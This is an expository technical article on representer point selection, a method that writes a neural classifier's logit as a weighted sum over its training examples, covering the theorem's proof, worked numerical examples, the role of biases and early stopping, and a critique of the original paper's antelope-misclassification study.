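# Representer point selection: explaining a network's prediction as a weighted sum over its training examples

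## Explaining a prediction by its training examples: the background

Representer point selection explains a neural network's output in terms of its training examples. For any input, it writes the network's score for a class as a sum with one term per training example. The sign and size of each term show how strongly that example counts for or against the class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. It belongs to a field known by several names, including training data attribution and influence analysis. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the field's task as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour to its training examples.

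In their 2018 paper, Yeh and colleagues used representer point selection to look for the training examples behind a network's errors. They took ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it further on animal photographs until it classified over 90 per cent of the test images correctly. It misclassified 15 of the 181 antelope pictures in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the method placed the same four training images among the strongest negative terms in the weighted sum. Antelopes are visible in all four, but the labels name another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that such labels had taught the network to lower its antelope score whenever small antelopes stand next to something larger. They suggested cleaning the training set or letting a picture carry several labels.

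The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the pictures suggest. The network also misclassified one of the four training images as a deer, and it misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes overall, 6 of them as deer. But deer look like antelopes, and a network trained on clean labels might well confuse them too. Testing whether the four images cause the errors would require deleting them, retraining, and testing the new network on the same twelve antelopes. Yeh and colleagues based their argument on the list of terms and the content of the images.

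### The parts of a classifier

Most of a deep network's layers serve to turn an input x, say an image, into a list of numbers called the feature vector, f(x). The last layer is much simpler. It is a matrix W with one row per class, and the network multiplies it with the feature vector to get one score per class:

Φ(x) = W f(x)

These scores are the logits. The logit of class j is the inner product of the j-th row of W with f(x), and it can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

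pⱼ(x) = exp(Φⱼ(x)) / Σₘ exp(Φₘ(x))

If deer and antelope are the only classes and their logits are 2 and 1, the softmax gives 73 per cent for deer and 27 per cent for antelope. Logits of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities, so a logit means little unless it is compared with the others. The four images explain the low antelope score, but the error depends on how far that score falls below the deer score, which is a separate sum with its own terms.

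During training, a loss function L measures how far the network's output for an example is from the example's label. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy, −log p(label). Its derivative with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − 1 if j is the label and pⱼ otherwise. The residual is the negative of this derivative, which equals the target minus the predicted probability. For example, if the network gives a picture labeled "zebra" a probability of 0.6 for zebra and 0.3 for antelope, the residual is +0.4 for zebra and −0.3 for antelope. Once the network confidently predicts an example's label, all of that example's residuals are close to zero.

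Training looks for parameters that make the following objective small:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

Here n is the number of training examples and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The last term is the L2 penalty, often called weight decay, and λ > 0 sets its strength. The penalty pulls every entry of W towards zero, while the losses pull towards values that fit the labels. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the objective is zero, so the two pulls cancel. Every minimum of a smooth objective is a stationary point, but so is every saddle point, so a network at a stationary point may not have the best possible parameters.

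### A share in a sum, or the effect of removal

A prediction can be "owed to" a training example in two senses, and a very small model can show the difference. Suppose a model predicts the next number in a series by averaging the numbers it has seen. If it has seen 2, 5 and 8, it predicts 5. This prediction is the sum 2/3 + 5/3 + 8/3, so each training number contributes a third of its value.

If we delete one number and average the rest, the prediction drops to 3.5 without the 8, rises to 6.5 without the 2, and stays the same without the 5. So the 5 supplies a third of the prediction, yet removing it changes nothing, and the 2 has a positive share even though including it lowers the prediction. The shares add up to the prediction, while the removal effects, measured as the original prediction minus the new one, add up to zero (1.5 for the 8, zero for the 5, and −1.5 for the 2).

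A share describes the trained model as it stands, and anyone can check it by adding up the terms. But it depends on how the sum is written. For example, 5 can also be written as a baseline of 5 plus the deviations −1, 0 and +1, which gives different shares and the same total. The removal effect concerns the model that training would have produced without the example. It doesn't depend on how the sum is written, but finding it requires retraining the model or estimating the result.

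The literature does not very carefully distinguish a training example's share of a prediction from the effect of removing that example. Yeh and colleagues ask how much a training point "affects" a prediction, which sounds like removal, but their theorem gives shares. They call a training example excitatory if its term in the sum is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same words for examples that improve or worsen some measure of quality, such as the loss on a test input. In their survey, they also classify representer points as an influence estimator, alongside methods that aim to estimate the effect of removal, though they note that some definitions of influence are orthogonal to each other.

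### Estimating the removal effect: the influence function

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the removal effect as a measurement on the trained model, such as its loss on one test input, minus the same measurement after retraining without the example. Computing this for every example in a training set of a million images would take a million further training runs.

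Even then the answer would be noisy. Networks start from random parameters and see their data in random batches, so two runs on identical data produce different networks, and a single comparison mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of this randomness. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare distributions of outcomes over many runs. In a small regression problem, they found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the runs disagree far more with one another. Near-duplicates also complicate the answer. If ten training images are almost the same, deleting one changes little because nine remain, but deleting all ten may change a great deal.

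Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an estimate from robust statistics into machine learning that needs no retraining. Let θ be all the parameters that training adjusts, and suppose training has found the minimum. Give the loss of one training example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. To first order this condition reads

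H Δ + ε ∇L(z) = 0, and so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with any penalty included. Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the loss on a test example is then

(loss without z) − (loss with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that the test loss would go up without z, so z was helpful. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang define their score for adding weight to z, which puts a minus sign in front, whereas *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines its score for removing z.

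The Hessian H determines how far the parameters move when a training example z is deleted. With a single parameter, H is the curvature of the loss, and the higher the curvature, the more firmly the remaining examples hold the parameter in place. With many parameters, H⁻¹ shrinks the gradient of the loss on z along directions of high curvature and stretches it along directions of low curvature. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points, and they tested what happens without it. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear layer applied directly to the pixels, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. When they included H⁻¹, many of the harmful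 examples were 7s.

For logistic regression on all ten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimated changes closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters whose training had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, they started each retraining from the existing parameters, so this result leaves out the randomness of a fresh start. They also had to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian because it was not positive definite, whereas the derivation assumes a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes move the estimate away from the removal effect it is meant to measure.

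### Kernels and the classical representer theorem

The idea of writing a prediction as a sum over training examples is much older than deep networks. It comes from the theory of kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. It has to be symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ it has to satisfy

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

This is the positive semi-definite condition. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* that the functions that meet it are exactly those that equal an inner product of the two inputs after mapping them into some space, possibly of infinite dimension. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is a common example. The inner product of two feature vectors, f(x)ᵀf(x′), is also a kernel as long as f stays fixed, because the double sum is then the squared length of Σᵢ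 cᵢ f(xᵢ).

Every kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It consists of weighted sums of the functions k(·, z), for arbitrary points z, together with their limits. The space has an inner product with a convenient property: for any function h in it,

⟨k(·, x), h⟩ = h(x)

The value of h at x is the inner product of h with the kernel function centred on x. The inner product also gives each function a length ‖h‖, which a learning method can penalise as weight decay penalises the size of W.

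The representer theorem concerns methods that choose h from this space by minimising a loss plus a penalty. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved it in 1971 for the squared loss with a quadratic penalty. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to any loss that depends on h only through its values at the training points, combined with any penalty g(‖h‖) for which g is strictly increasing. Every minimiser then has the form

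h(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

with one term for each of the n training examples. The search may range over a space of infinite dimension, but the solution comes down to n numbers.

The proof splits any candidate h into two parts, h = s + v, where s is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ) at the training points and v is orthogonal to all of them. The value of h at a training point xⱼ is ⟨k(·, xⱼ), s + v⟩ = ⟨k(·, xⱼ), s⟩, so the loss does not depend on v. By Pythagoras, ‖h‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖², so removing a nonzero v reduces the penalty without changing the loss. Any minimiser must therefore have v = 0.

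In a linear model, the kernel is xᵀx′ and the functions are h(x) = wᵀx, so by the theorem the minimising w is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, its weight doesn't affect the training loss, so the penalty sets that weight to zero. Without a penalty, the weight could take any value, and no weighted sum of training images could produce a nonzero one. Schölkopf and colleagues note that it matters that g is strictly increasing for the same reason. If g is flat over some range, a minimiser of the required form still exists whenever any minimiser does, but there may be others that are not of that form.

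The theorem does not carry over directly to a deep network. It requires a kernel that is fixed before training, whereas a network learns its features, so the similarity f(x)ᵀf(x′) changes during training. The proof also requires that the function remain admissible after v is dropped, but the sum or difference of two networks with the same architecture is generally not a network of the same size. Finally, the theorem describes minimisers, and finding the global minimum for a deep network is, as Yeh and colleagues put it, "difficult, if not impossible". They therefore took the features as fixed after training and required only that the last layer, with its L2 penalty, be at a stationary point.

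## Decomposing a logit into a weighted sum over training examples

With fixed features, the last layer of a network is a linear model. The classical representer theorem expresses the minimiser of such a model as a weighted sum over training examples but does not give the coefficients. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2004) derived them in *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods* for quadratic penalties and any convex loss, building on earlier results for differentiable losses. Each coefficient is proportional to the derivative of the loss on its own training example. Theorem 3.1 of Yeh and colleagues gives the same formula for the last layer of a neural network and requires only a stationary point.

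### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a network computes its logits as Φ(x) = W f(x), and W is at a stationary point of the objective

(1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

for some λ > 0. Then for every input x, inside or outside the training set,

Φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ)

The weight αᵢ is a list with one number per class, because the loss has a derivative with respect to each logit. The logit of class j is the sum of αᵢⱼ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) over all n training examples, where αᵢⱼ is the entry of αᵢ for class j.

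The proof starts from the gradient with respect to W. The entry of W in row j and column k multiplies the k-th feature and affects only the logit of class j. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to that entry is therefore the derivative with respect to the logit, ∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φⱼ(xᵢ), times the k-th feature of xᵢ. Collecting all entries in a matrix, adding the gradient of the penalty, which is 2λW, and setting the total to zero gives

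(1/n) Σᵢ [∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = 0

Now solve for W:

W = −(1/2λn) Σᵢ [∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)ᵀ = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀ

So each row of W is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. Multiplying both sides by the feature vector f(x) of the test input gives Φ(x) on the left and the sum in the theorem on the right, which completes the proof.

The weights αᵢ depend on the logits of the training examples, which depend on W, so W appears on both sides of its own equation and training has to find it first. Where the losses and the penalty balance, each training example pulls the rows of W along its feature vector with a strength proportional to its residual. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe αᵢ as a training example's resistance to shrinking W.

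The argument uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's parameters, so the layers below need not be at a stationary point. f may even be the identity, which makes the network a linear classifier on the raw input. The theorem also holds for a network with random, untrained features once its last layer has been fitted. The exactness of the sum is therefore no evidence that the features are good, or that the similarity f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) matches what a person would call similar.

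Although the condition allows any stationary point, the last layer has only one for a given set of features, its global minimum. This is because cross-entropy is convex in W when the features are fixed, and the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. Ordinary training rarely reaches this minimum exactly, so users of the method usually have to optimise the last layer further. Although it surveys methods for explaining existing language models, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that one could class this method as intrinsic, meaning that the explanation comes from the model's design, because the decomposition depends on how the last layer was trained.

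*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) calls αᵢ the global importance of a training example, because it is the same for every test input, and calls the similarity f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) its local importance. Their product is the representer value. A training example can have a large representer value only if the network still has a sizeable residual on it and its features resemble those of the test input. Tsai and colleagues write the penalty with a factor of λ/2, so their weights have 1/(λn) where Yeh and colleagues have 1/(2λn).

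### The weights for softmax cross-entropy

For softmax cross-entropy, the residual for class j is tⱼ − pⱼ, where the target tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The weights are therefore

αᵢⱼ = (tᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) / (2λn)

The picture labelled "zebra", for example, had residuals of 0.4 for zebra and −0.3 for antelope. With 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.001, the denominator is 2, so the picture's weights are 0.2 for zebra, −0.15 for antelope, and −0.05 for the remaining classes together. The weight for the labelled class is always positive and the others are negative, because a softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each training example therefore raises the logit of its own class and lowers the logits of all the others for test inputs with similar features.

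A training example's weights sum to zero across the classes, because its targets and its probabilities both sum to one. Its representer values therefore also sum to zero, and so do the logits of every input at a stationary point of this objective. The penalty is what forces the logits to sum to zero, since adding the same number to all of them would leave the probabilities unchanged. If a last layer without a bias produces logits that don't sum to zero, it cannot be at a stationary point, which gives a quick check on any claimed decomposition.

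The formula also limits how well a penalised network can fit its training data. If every residual were zero, every weight would be zero, and so would W. But a network with W = 0 gives all classes the same probability, which leaves large residuals. So some training error has to remain, and the examples with the most error have the largest weights. An ordinary zebra photograph that the network classifies with 99.9 per cent confidence has almost no weight for zebra, while an odd or mislabelled one may have a large weight. Ranking examples by representer value therefore favours those that resemble the test input and that the network fits poorly, rather than the most typical examples of a class. Many ordinary examples can still add up to a large part of a logit.

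### A worked example with three training points

A model with two features and one output is small enough to work out by hand. It is trained with the squared loss ½(Φ − y)², whose derivative with respect to Φ is Φ − y, and a penalty chosen so that 2λn = 1. The weight of each training example is then its residual, yᵢ − Φ(xᵢ). The three training examples have feature vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), with targets 1, 1 and −1.

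With W = (w₁, w₂), the stationarity condition W = Σᵢ (yᵢ − W f(xᵢ)) f(xᵢ)ᵀ becomes two linear equations:

2.64 w₁ + 0.48 w₂ = 1.8

0.48 w₁ + 2.36 w₂ = −0.4

The solution is W = (0.74, −0.32). The model's outputs on the training examples are 0.74, 0.40 and −0.32, so the weights are 0.26, 0.60 and −0.68. They do reproduce W:

0.26 · (1, 0) + 0.60 · (0.8, 0.6) − 0.68 · (0, 1) = (0.74, −0.32)

For a test point with features (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by W directly gives a score of 0.6 · 0.74 − 0.8 · 0.32 = 0.188. The representer values add up to the same number.

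| Training features | Target | Model output | Weight α | Similarity to test point | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.156 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.576 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.32 | −0.68 | 0.80 | −0.544 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.188 |

The score is small because two large terms nearly cancel. The training data contain a good deal of evidence on both sides of this point, which the score alone doesn't show. Each representer value is an example's share of the fitted model's score, not the effect of removing that example. Refitting without the second example lowers the score by 0.288, half of that example's share.

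The same weights give quite different explanations for other test points. At (1, 0), the third training example has the largest weight of the three but contributes nothing, because its similarity to the test point is zero. The first example has a target of 1 and a positive weight, but its similarity to (−0.6, 0.8) is negative, so it lowers the score there by 0.156. An example's target alone therefore determines the sign of its representer value only if the similarities are all positive.

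### Other weights with the same sum

The decomposition is exact but not unique. In the three-point example, the second feature vector is a combination of the other two, since (0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1). The weights 0.74, 0 and −0.32 therefore give the same W and the same score for every input. With these weights, the second example, which has the largest share in the table, contributes nothing to the score of the test point at (0.6, 0.8). The first contributes 0.444 and the third −0.256, which again add up to 0.188.

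Tsai and colleagues prove that, in general, adding any vector v with Kv = 0 to the weights leaves the function unchanged, where K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Nonzero vectors of this kind exist whenever there are more training examples than features. This is the normal case for an image classifier, since even the last layer of ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features. Tsai and colleagues keep the weights given by the loss derivative because these measure how sensitive the loss is to the model's prediction.

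This choice seems sensible because each weight then depends only on the example's own residual, and two identical examples get the same weight. But it needs this separate argument, since weights that give the second example nothing could also add up to the logit. The exact sum therefore doesn't justify how the method divides the logit among the training examples.

### What happens to a bias

Many last layers add a constant to each logit, so that Φ(x) = W f(x) + b. Yeh and colleagues state their theorem without this bias. If the penalty covers only W, the derivation for W goes through as before and gives

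Φ(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x)

The bias remains as a separate term that belongs to no training example. It also constrains the weights. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to b must be zero too, and since no penalty acts on b, this gradient is just the average of the loss derivatives. It follows that

Σᵢ αᵢ = 0

for every class. De Vito and colleagues derive this condition as a special case of a result for more general unpenalised terms. For a softmax classifier, it means that the average probability the network gives a class over the training set equals the share of training examples with that label. It also means that the positive and negative weights for each class balance exactly.

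The part of a score that is not assigned to training examples can be large. Adding an unpenalised bias to the three-point model and solving again gives weights of 0.189, 0.566 and −0.755, which sum to zero, and a bias of 0.170. The score of the test point at (0.6, 0.8) becomes 0.223. The three representer values add up to 0.053, so the bias supplies about three quarters of the score. A user who lists the training examples behind such a score should also report the bias.

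Penalising the bias with the same λ removes the problem. The bias then acts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, and the stationarity condition gives b = Σᵢ αᵢ, so the weights no longer have to sum to zero. Each training example's term becomes αᵢ (f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) + 1), and the terms again add up to the whole logit.

### Excitatory and inhibitory animals

The antelope case comes from the Animals with Attributes study, in which Yeh and colleagues listed the three strongest excitatory and three strongest inhibitory training images for each of several test photographs. For a picture of three grizzly bears, the excitatory images also showed grizzly bears, while the inhibitory ones were similar-looking images with a different label. For a rhino, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras that might be mistaken for a rhino. Yeh and colleagues argue that inhibitory examples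 are more valuable than excitatory ones because they help explain why a network does not choose a class.

They also tried the method on text, using a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.5 per cent accuracy. For one review that the network classified as negative, both the strongest excitatory and the strongest inhibitory review contained negative language, but the inhibitory review was favourable overall and used that language to describe a character in the film. This plausibly explains why the two reviews had opposite effects on the prediction, but it is only one example.

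Some of this pattern follows from the formula. ResNet-50 computes its feature vector by averaging nonnegative numbers, so the similarity of two images can't be negative. With labels as targets, every training image labelled "grizzly bear" would have a positive weight for that class and every other image a negative one. The separation of grizzly bears from other animals would then follow from the labels, and the method's contribution would be the ranking, which depends on the size of the residuals and the similarity of the features.

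For the animal photographs, however, Yeh and colleagues did not use labels as targets. They refitted the last layer to imitate the probabilities of the network they had already trained, so the weights are

αᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) / (2λn)

where qᵢⱼ is the probability from the original network and pᵢⱼ the probability from the refitted one. An image has a negative weight for antelope when the refitted network gives it a higher antelope probability than the original did. The penalty tends to make the refitted network less confident, so the positive weight will usually go to the class that the original network predicted, whatever the label.

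The labels of the four recurring training images, which Yeh and colleagues blame for the antelope errors, can affect the weights only through what the original network learned from them. The original network classified one of the four images as a deer, so that image's target in the refit was mostly "deer", whatever its label. Its negative weight for antelope therefore doesn't come directly from the label.

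The recurrence of the four images is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For four test images with the same predicted class, they got the same three training images in the same order. They attribute this to the product αᵢ f(xᵢ), which dominates the ranking because the feature vectors of test images within a class differ too little to change it much. If a network mistakes twelve antelopes for deer, their features are probably similar too, so their lists would likely overlap whether or not the shared images had anything to do with the error.

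Yeh and colleagues do not report whether the same four images also top the inhibitory lists for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the images do, they cannot by themselves explain why the network misclassified the other 12. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how often the four images recur: for all 12 errors according to the text, but for "almost all" according to the figure caption.

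The decomposition can also explain the gap between the deer score and the antelope score, which decides the error. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

Φ_deer(x) − Φ_antelope(x) = Σᵢ (αᵢ,deer − αᵢ,antelope) f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x)

Suppose the targets are labels, and the network gives a training picture of a zebra a probability of 0.3 for antelope and 0.05 for deer. The residuals are −0.3 and −0.05, so the picture lowers both scores but shifts the comparison towards deer by 0.25, before scaling and weighting by similarity. If the network gave both classes 0.3, the picture would have no effect on the choice between them. The antelope term is the same in both cases, so to explain a confusion between two classes, it would be better to rank images by the difference between their terms for the two classes.

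Even when the sum is right, removing an example with a large term may barely change what the model learns. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of deletion test that the antelope study lacks, on a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. They fitted a linear probe, a linear classifier on the network's internal activations, to tell males from females. Then they split its output into contributions from its training images and added these up for each gorilla. Blackbacks, maturing males whose sex is hard to see, contributed more to the probe than their number would suggest. Yet removing all the images of any one gorilla and refitting the probe hardly changed its performance on unfamiliar gorillas.

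They conclude that the training set contains the information about sex many times over. The four antelope images might be just as replaceable. However, the gorilla test measured how well the probe separated the sexes over a whole set of gorillas, so the score of a single image could still have changed. The test also refitted only the probe and left the network's features unchanged. Testing whether training on the labels made the network overlook antelopes would require retraining the whole network.

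### Splitting a sensitivity map

A sensitivity map shows how strongly a logit would respond to a small change in each pixel of the input. It is the gradient of the logit with respect to the image, usually drawn as a heatmap. Since the logit is a sum over training examples, its gradient is too:

∂Φⱼ(x)/∂x = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ ∂(f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x))/∂x

Only f(x) changes with the test image, while the weights and the training feature vectors stay constant. Each training example therefore has its own map, which shows how its representer value would respond to changes in the test image. Each map covers the pixels of the test image, not those of the training image. A bias in the last layer doesn't affect the maps because its derivative with respect to the input is zero.

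If the two features in the three-point example are the raw inputs, the sensitivity map of the score is W itself, (0.74, −0.32). It splits into (0.26, 0) for the first training example, (0.48, 0.36) for the second and (0, −0.68) for the third. The score falls as the second input rises, but the second training example contributes +0.36 to that sensitivity, which the overall map doesn't show. In this linear model the maps are the same for every test point, but in a deep network they vary because a pixel's effect on the features depends on the rest of the image.

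Yeh and colleagues illustrated the split with images of a zebra and a moose. They computed the maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The averaged maps still add up to the overall map, as long as one doesn't take absolute values before adding them. The overall map for the zebra focused on its face. Of the four most influential training images, the one that showed a zebra's face most clearly had the map most focused on the head, while the maps of the other three put more weight on the background. For the moose, three of the training images showed distinctive body features, and their maps highlighted the animal more than the map of the fourth image, which showed more background.

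These two cases fit the idea that the maps highlight what a training image shares with the test image, but Yeh and colleagues judged the maps by eye. A gradient also measures how the representer value responds to small changes, not how much each part of the image contributes to it. A zebra's stripes might supply most of a representer value and still have a weak gradient if the features that respond to them are saturated.

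*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) divides each training example's representer value into one part per feature, which is possible because the similarity f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) is a sum of products, one for each feature. It then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to pass these parts back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels while preserving their total. Doing this for both images gives one heatmap for the test image and one for the training image. *DualView* takes its weights from a different model of the last layer, but the split works for any weights. In one example, a network mistook a slanted handwritten 9 for a 3, and the heatmaps matched the three horizontal strokes of training 3s to parts of the 9.

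Nolting and colleagues used the same technique on their gorillas. For a test image of a female, the heatmaps concentrated on her face and body, but also on the infant she was nursing. An infant is a fair clue to the sex of the adult holding it, but a probe that relied on it could fail on females without young. Nolting and colleagues treat the infant as a potential shortcut. One could test this by covering the infant in the test images and checking whether the probe's score for "female" falls.

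## Bringing a trained network to a stationary point

The theorem requires an L2 penalty on the last layer and a gradient of exactly zero. Many trained networks lack the penalty, and hardly any reach a gradient of zero.

Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula for the training examples' weights divides by zero. There may also be no stationary point. If W classifies every training example correctly, doubling W makes every prediction more confident and lowers the cross-entropy. W can therefore grow forever while the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Yolcu and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, the direction of W approaches that of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. They fit that classifier directly, which still gives them an exact optimum.

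The penalty gives the training objective a stationary point, but ordinary training doesn't settle on it. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The gradient of a batch is generally not zero even where the gradient over the whole training set is, so the weights keep moving. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) observes that the weights of a neural network do not necessarily converge during training, although some properties of the learned function can converge in distribution. Many people also stop training early to avoid overfitting. Sui and colleagues think that most classifiers come near convergence before deployment, except when training is stopped early. Whether that is near enough depends on λ, which affects the size of the error.

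### Finishing the last layer

Yeh and colleagues offer two remedies. The simpler one is for people who train the network themselves. They add λ‖W‖² to the objective, train with stochastic gradient descent, and then finish the last layer with a more precise optimiser. One option is gradient descent with line search, which computes the gradient over all training examples and shortens each step until the objective falls by enough. The other is L-BFGS, which estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients and uses it to choose better steps.

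This last stage takes little compute because only W changes. The lower layers stay fixed, so the feature vector of each training example has to be computed only once.

Yeh and colleagues argue that the penalty does no harm, since weight decay is common and does not reduce accuracy. That is reasonable for a penalty of the usual strength, but a much stronger one, chosen to make the optimisation easier, could well reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to measure accuracy again after the refit.

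### The error from stopping early

Suppose the optimiser stops at a W where the gradient is not zero but some matrix G:

(1/n) Σᵢ [∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = G

Solving for W and multiplying by f(x), as in the proof of the theorem, now gives

Φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) + G f(x)/(2λ)

The sum over training examples differs from the logits by the last term, which does not belong to any training example and varies with the test input. Because this term is divided by 2λ, a small penalty magnifies it. A typical weight decay setting of 0.0005 corresponds to 2λ = 0.0005, so the remaining gradient is multiplied by 2,000.

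A network's predictions can look fully converged while its decomposition is still noticeably wrong, as happens in the model with three training points from the previous section. The model's minimum is at W = (0.74, −0.32), where the test point with features (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.188. If training stops at (0.70, −0.30), the score is 0.180, only 0.008 too low. But the residuals are then 0.30, 0.62 and −0.70, and the three representer values add up to 0.215, which is 0.035 more than the score they are meant to equal.

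A reimplementation of the method by the programmer Shiina18 runs for up to 40,000 steps with λ = 0.003. It can stop sooner only if the entries of the gradient have averaged less than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. A gradient near this threshold can still leave a noticeable error. If a network has 512 features of size 1 and every entry of G is 10⁻⁶, the missing part of each logit is 512 · 10⁻⁶ / 0.006, or about 0.09. Subtracting the sum from the directly computed logit gives the actual error for any input.

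### Imitating the given network

Often the network already exists and somebody wants to know why it made a particular prediction. Retraining it with a penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, whose training examples would then explain the wrong predictions. For this case, Yeh and colleagues keep the given network as a teacher. They fit a student, which has the same features but a new last layer, to the teacher's outputs instead of the labels:

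(1/n) Σᵢ L(Φ_T(xᵢ), Φ(xᵢ)) + λ‖W‖²

Here Φ_T are the teacher's logits and Φ the student's. The method requires a loss that is "suitable" to σ, the activation function the network applies to its logits. A convex loss is suitable if every Φ that minimises it gives σ(Φ) = σ(Φ_T), so without a penalty the student would reproduce the teacher's output exactly.

For the softmax, they use the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities q and the student's probabilities p:

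L = −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class j is pⱼ − qⱼ. These derivatives are all zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal, so the loss is suitable.

The ReLU, max(z, 0), is the most common activation inside a network. For a single neuron, the loss is

L = ½ max(Φ, 0) Φ − max(Φ_T, 0) Φ

and its derivative is max(Φ, 0) − max(Φ_T, 0), again the student's output minus the teacher's. If the teacher's neuron is active, the only minimum is at Φ = Φ_T. If it is inactive, every Φ ≤ 0 is a minimum, and the ReLU turns all of these into zero. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the maximum around Φ_T. With a negative Φ_T, that version of the loss would fall without limit as Φ falls, so the version in the main text is the one to use.

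The ReLU loss extends the method to hidden layers. One can treat the part of the network up to a given neuron as a separate network and decompose that neuron's input into a sum over training examples. Yeh and colleagues add that one can derive a suitable loss for any activation. If the activation σ is continuous, never decreases and acts on a single number, one suitable loss is the integral of σ(z) from zero to Φ, minus σ(Φ_T) Φ. With no activation, this loss is the squared error, up to a constant.

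In each of these cases, the weight αᵢ of a training example is the teacher's output minus the student's, divided by 2λn, as in the antelope study. Correcting the dataset's labels after the teacher is trained would therefore not change the explanations. A mislabelled image gets a large weight only if the student's output on it is far from the teacher's. To look for mislabelled images, Yeh and colleagues instead trained on the labels, with a penalty.

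The student starts with the teacher's last layer, so their predictions match. Every weight αᵢ is therefore zero, and so is the weighted sum, whatever the logit. But the gradient is 2λW, which is tiny if λ is small. For λ = 10⁻⁵ and entries of W around 0.05, it is about 10⁻⁶, so an optimiser with that tolerance might stop without taking a step. It would be safer to require that the gradient be small compared with 2λW.

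### Probabilities match, logits shift

With the softmax loss, the student generally cannot reproduce the teacher's logits, even if λ is very small, because the student's logits sum to zero across the classes at a stationary point. The same is true of a network fitted to labels.

The teacher's logits don't have to sum to zero. Suppose a two-class teacher gives a picture logits of 12 for deer and 11 for antelope. A student that matches its probabilities must have logits of 0.5 and −0.5, so the representer values for deer add up to 0.5, not 12. In effect, the method explains how far the teacher's logit for a class is above or below the average of its logits for that input, and that average can differ between inputs.

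This shift doesn't change the softmax's output, so deer and antelope can still be compared as before. But a positive sum doesn't mean that the teacher's logit is positive. Anyone who needs the teacher's logits themselves could fit the student to them with the squared error, whose weights don't have to add up to zero.

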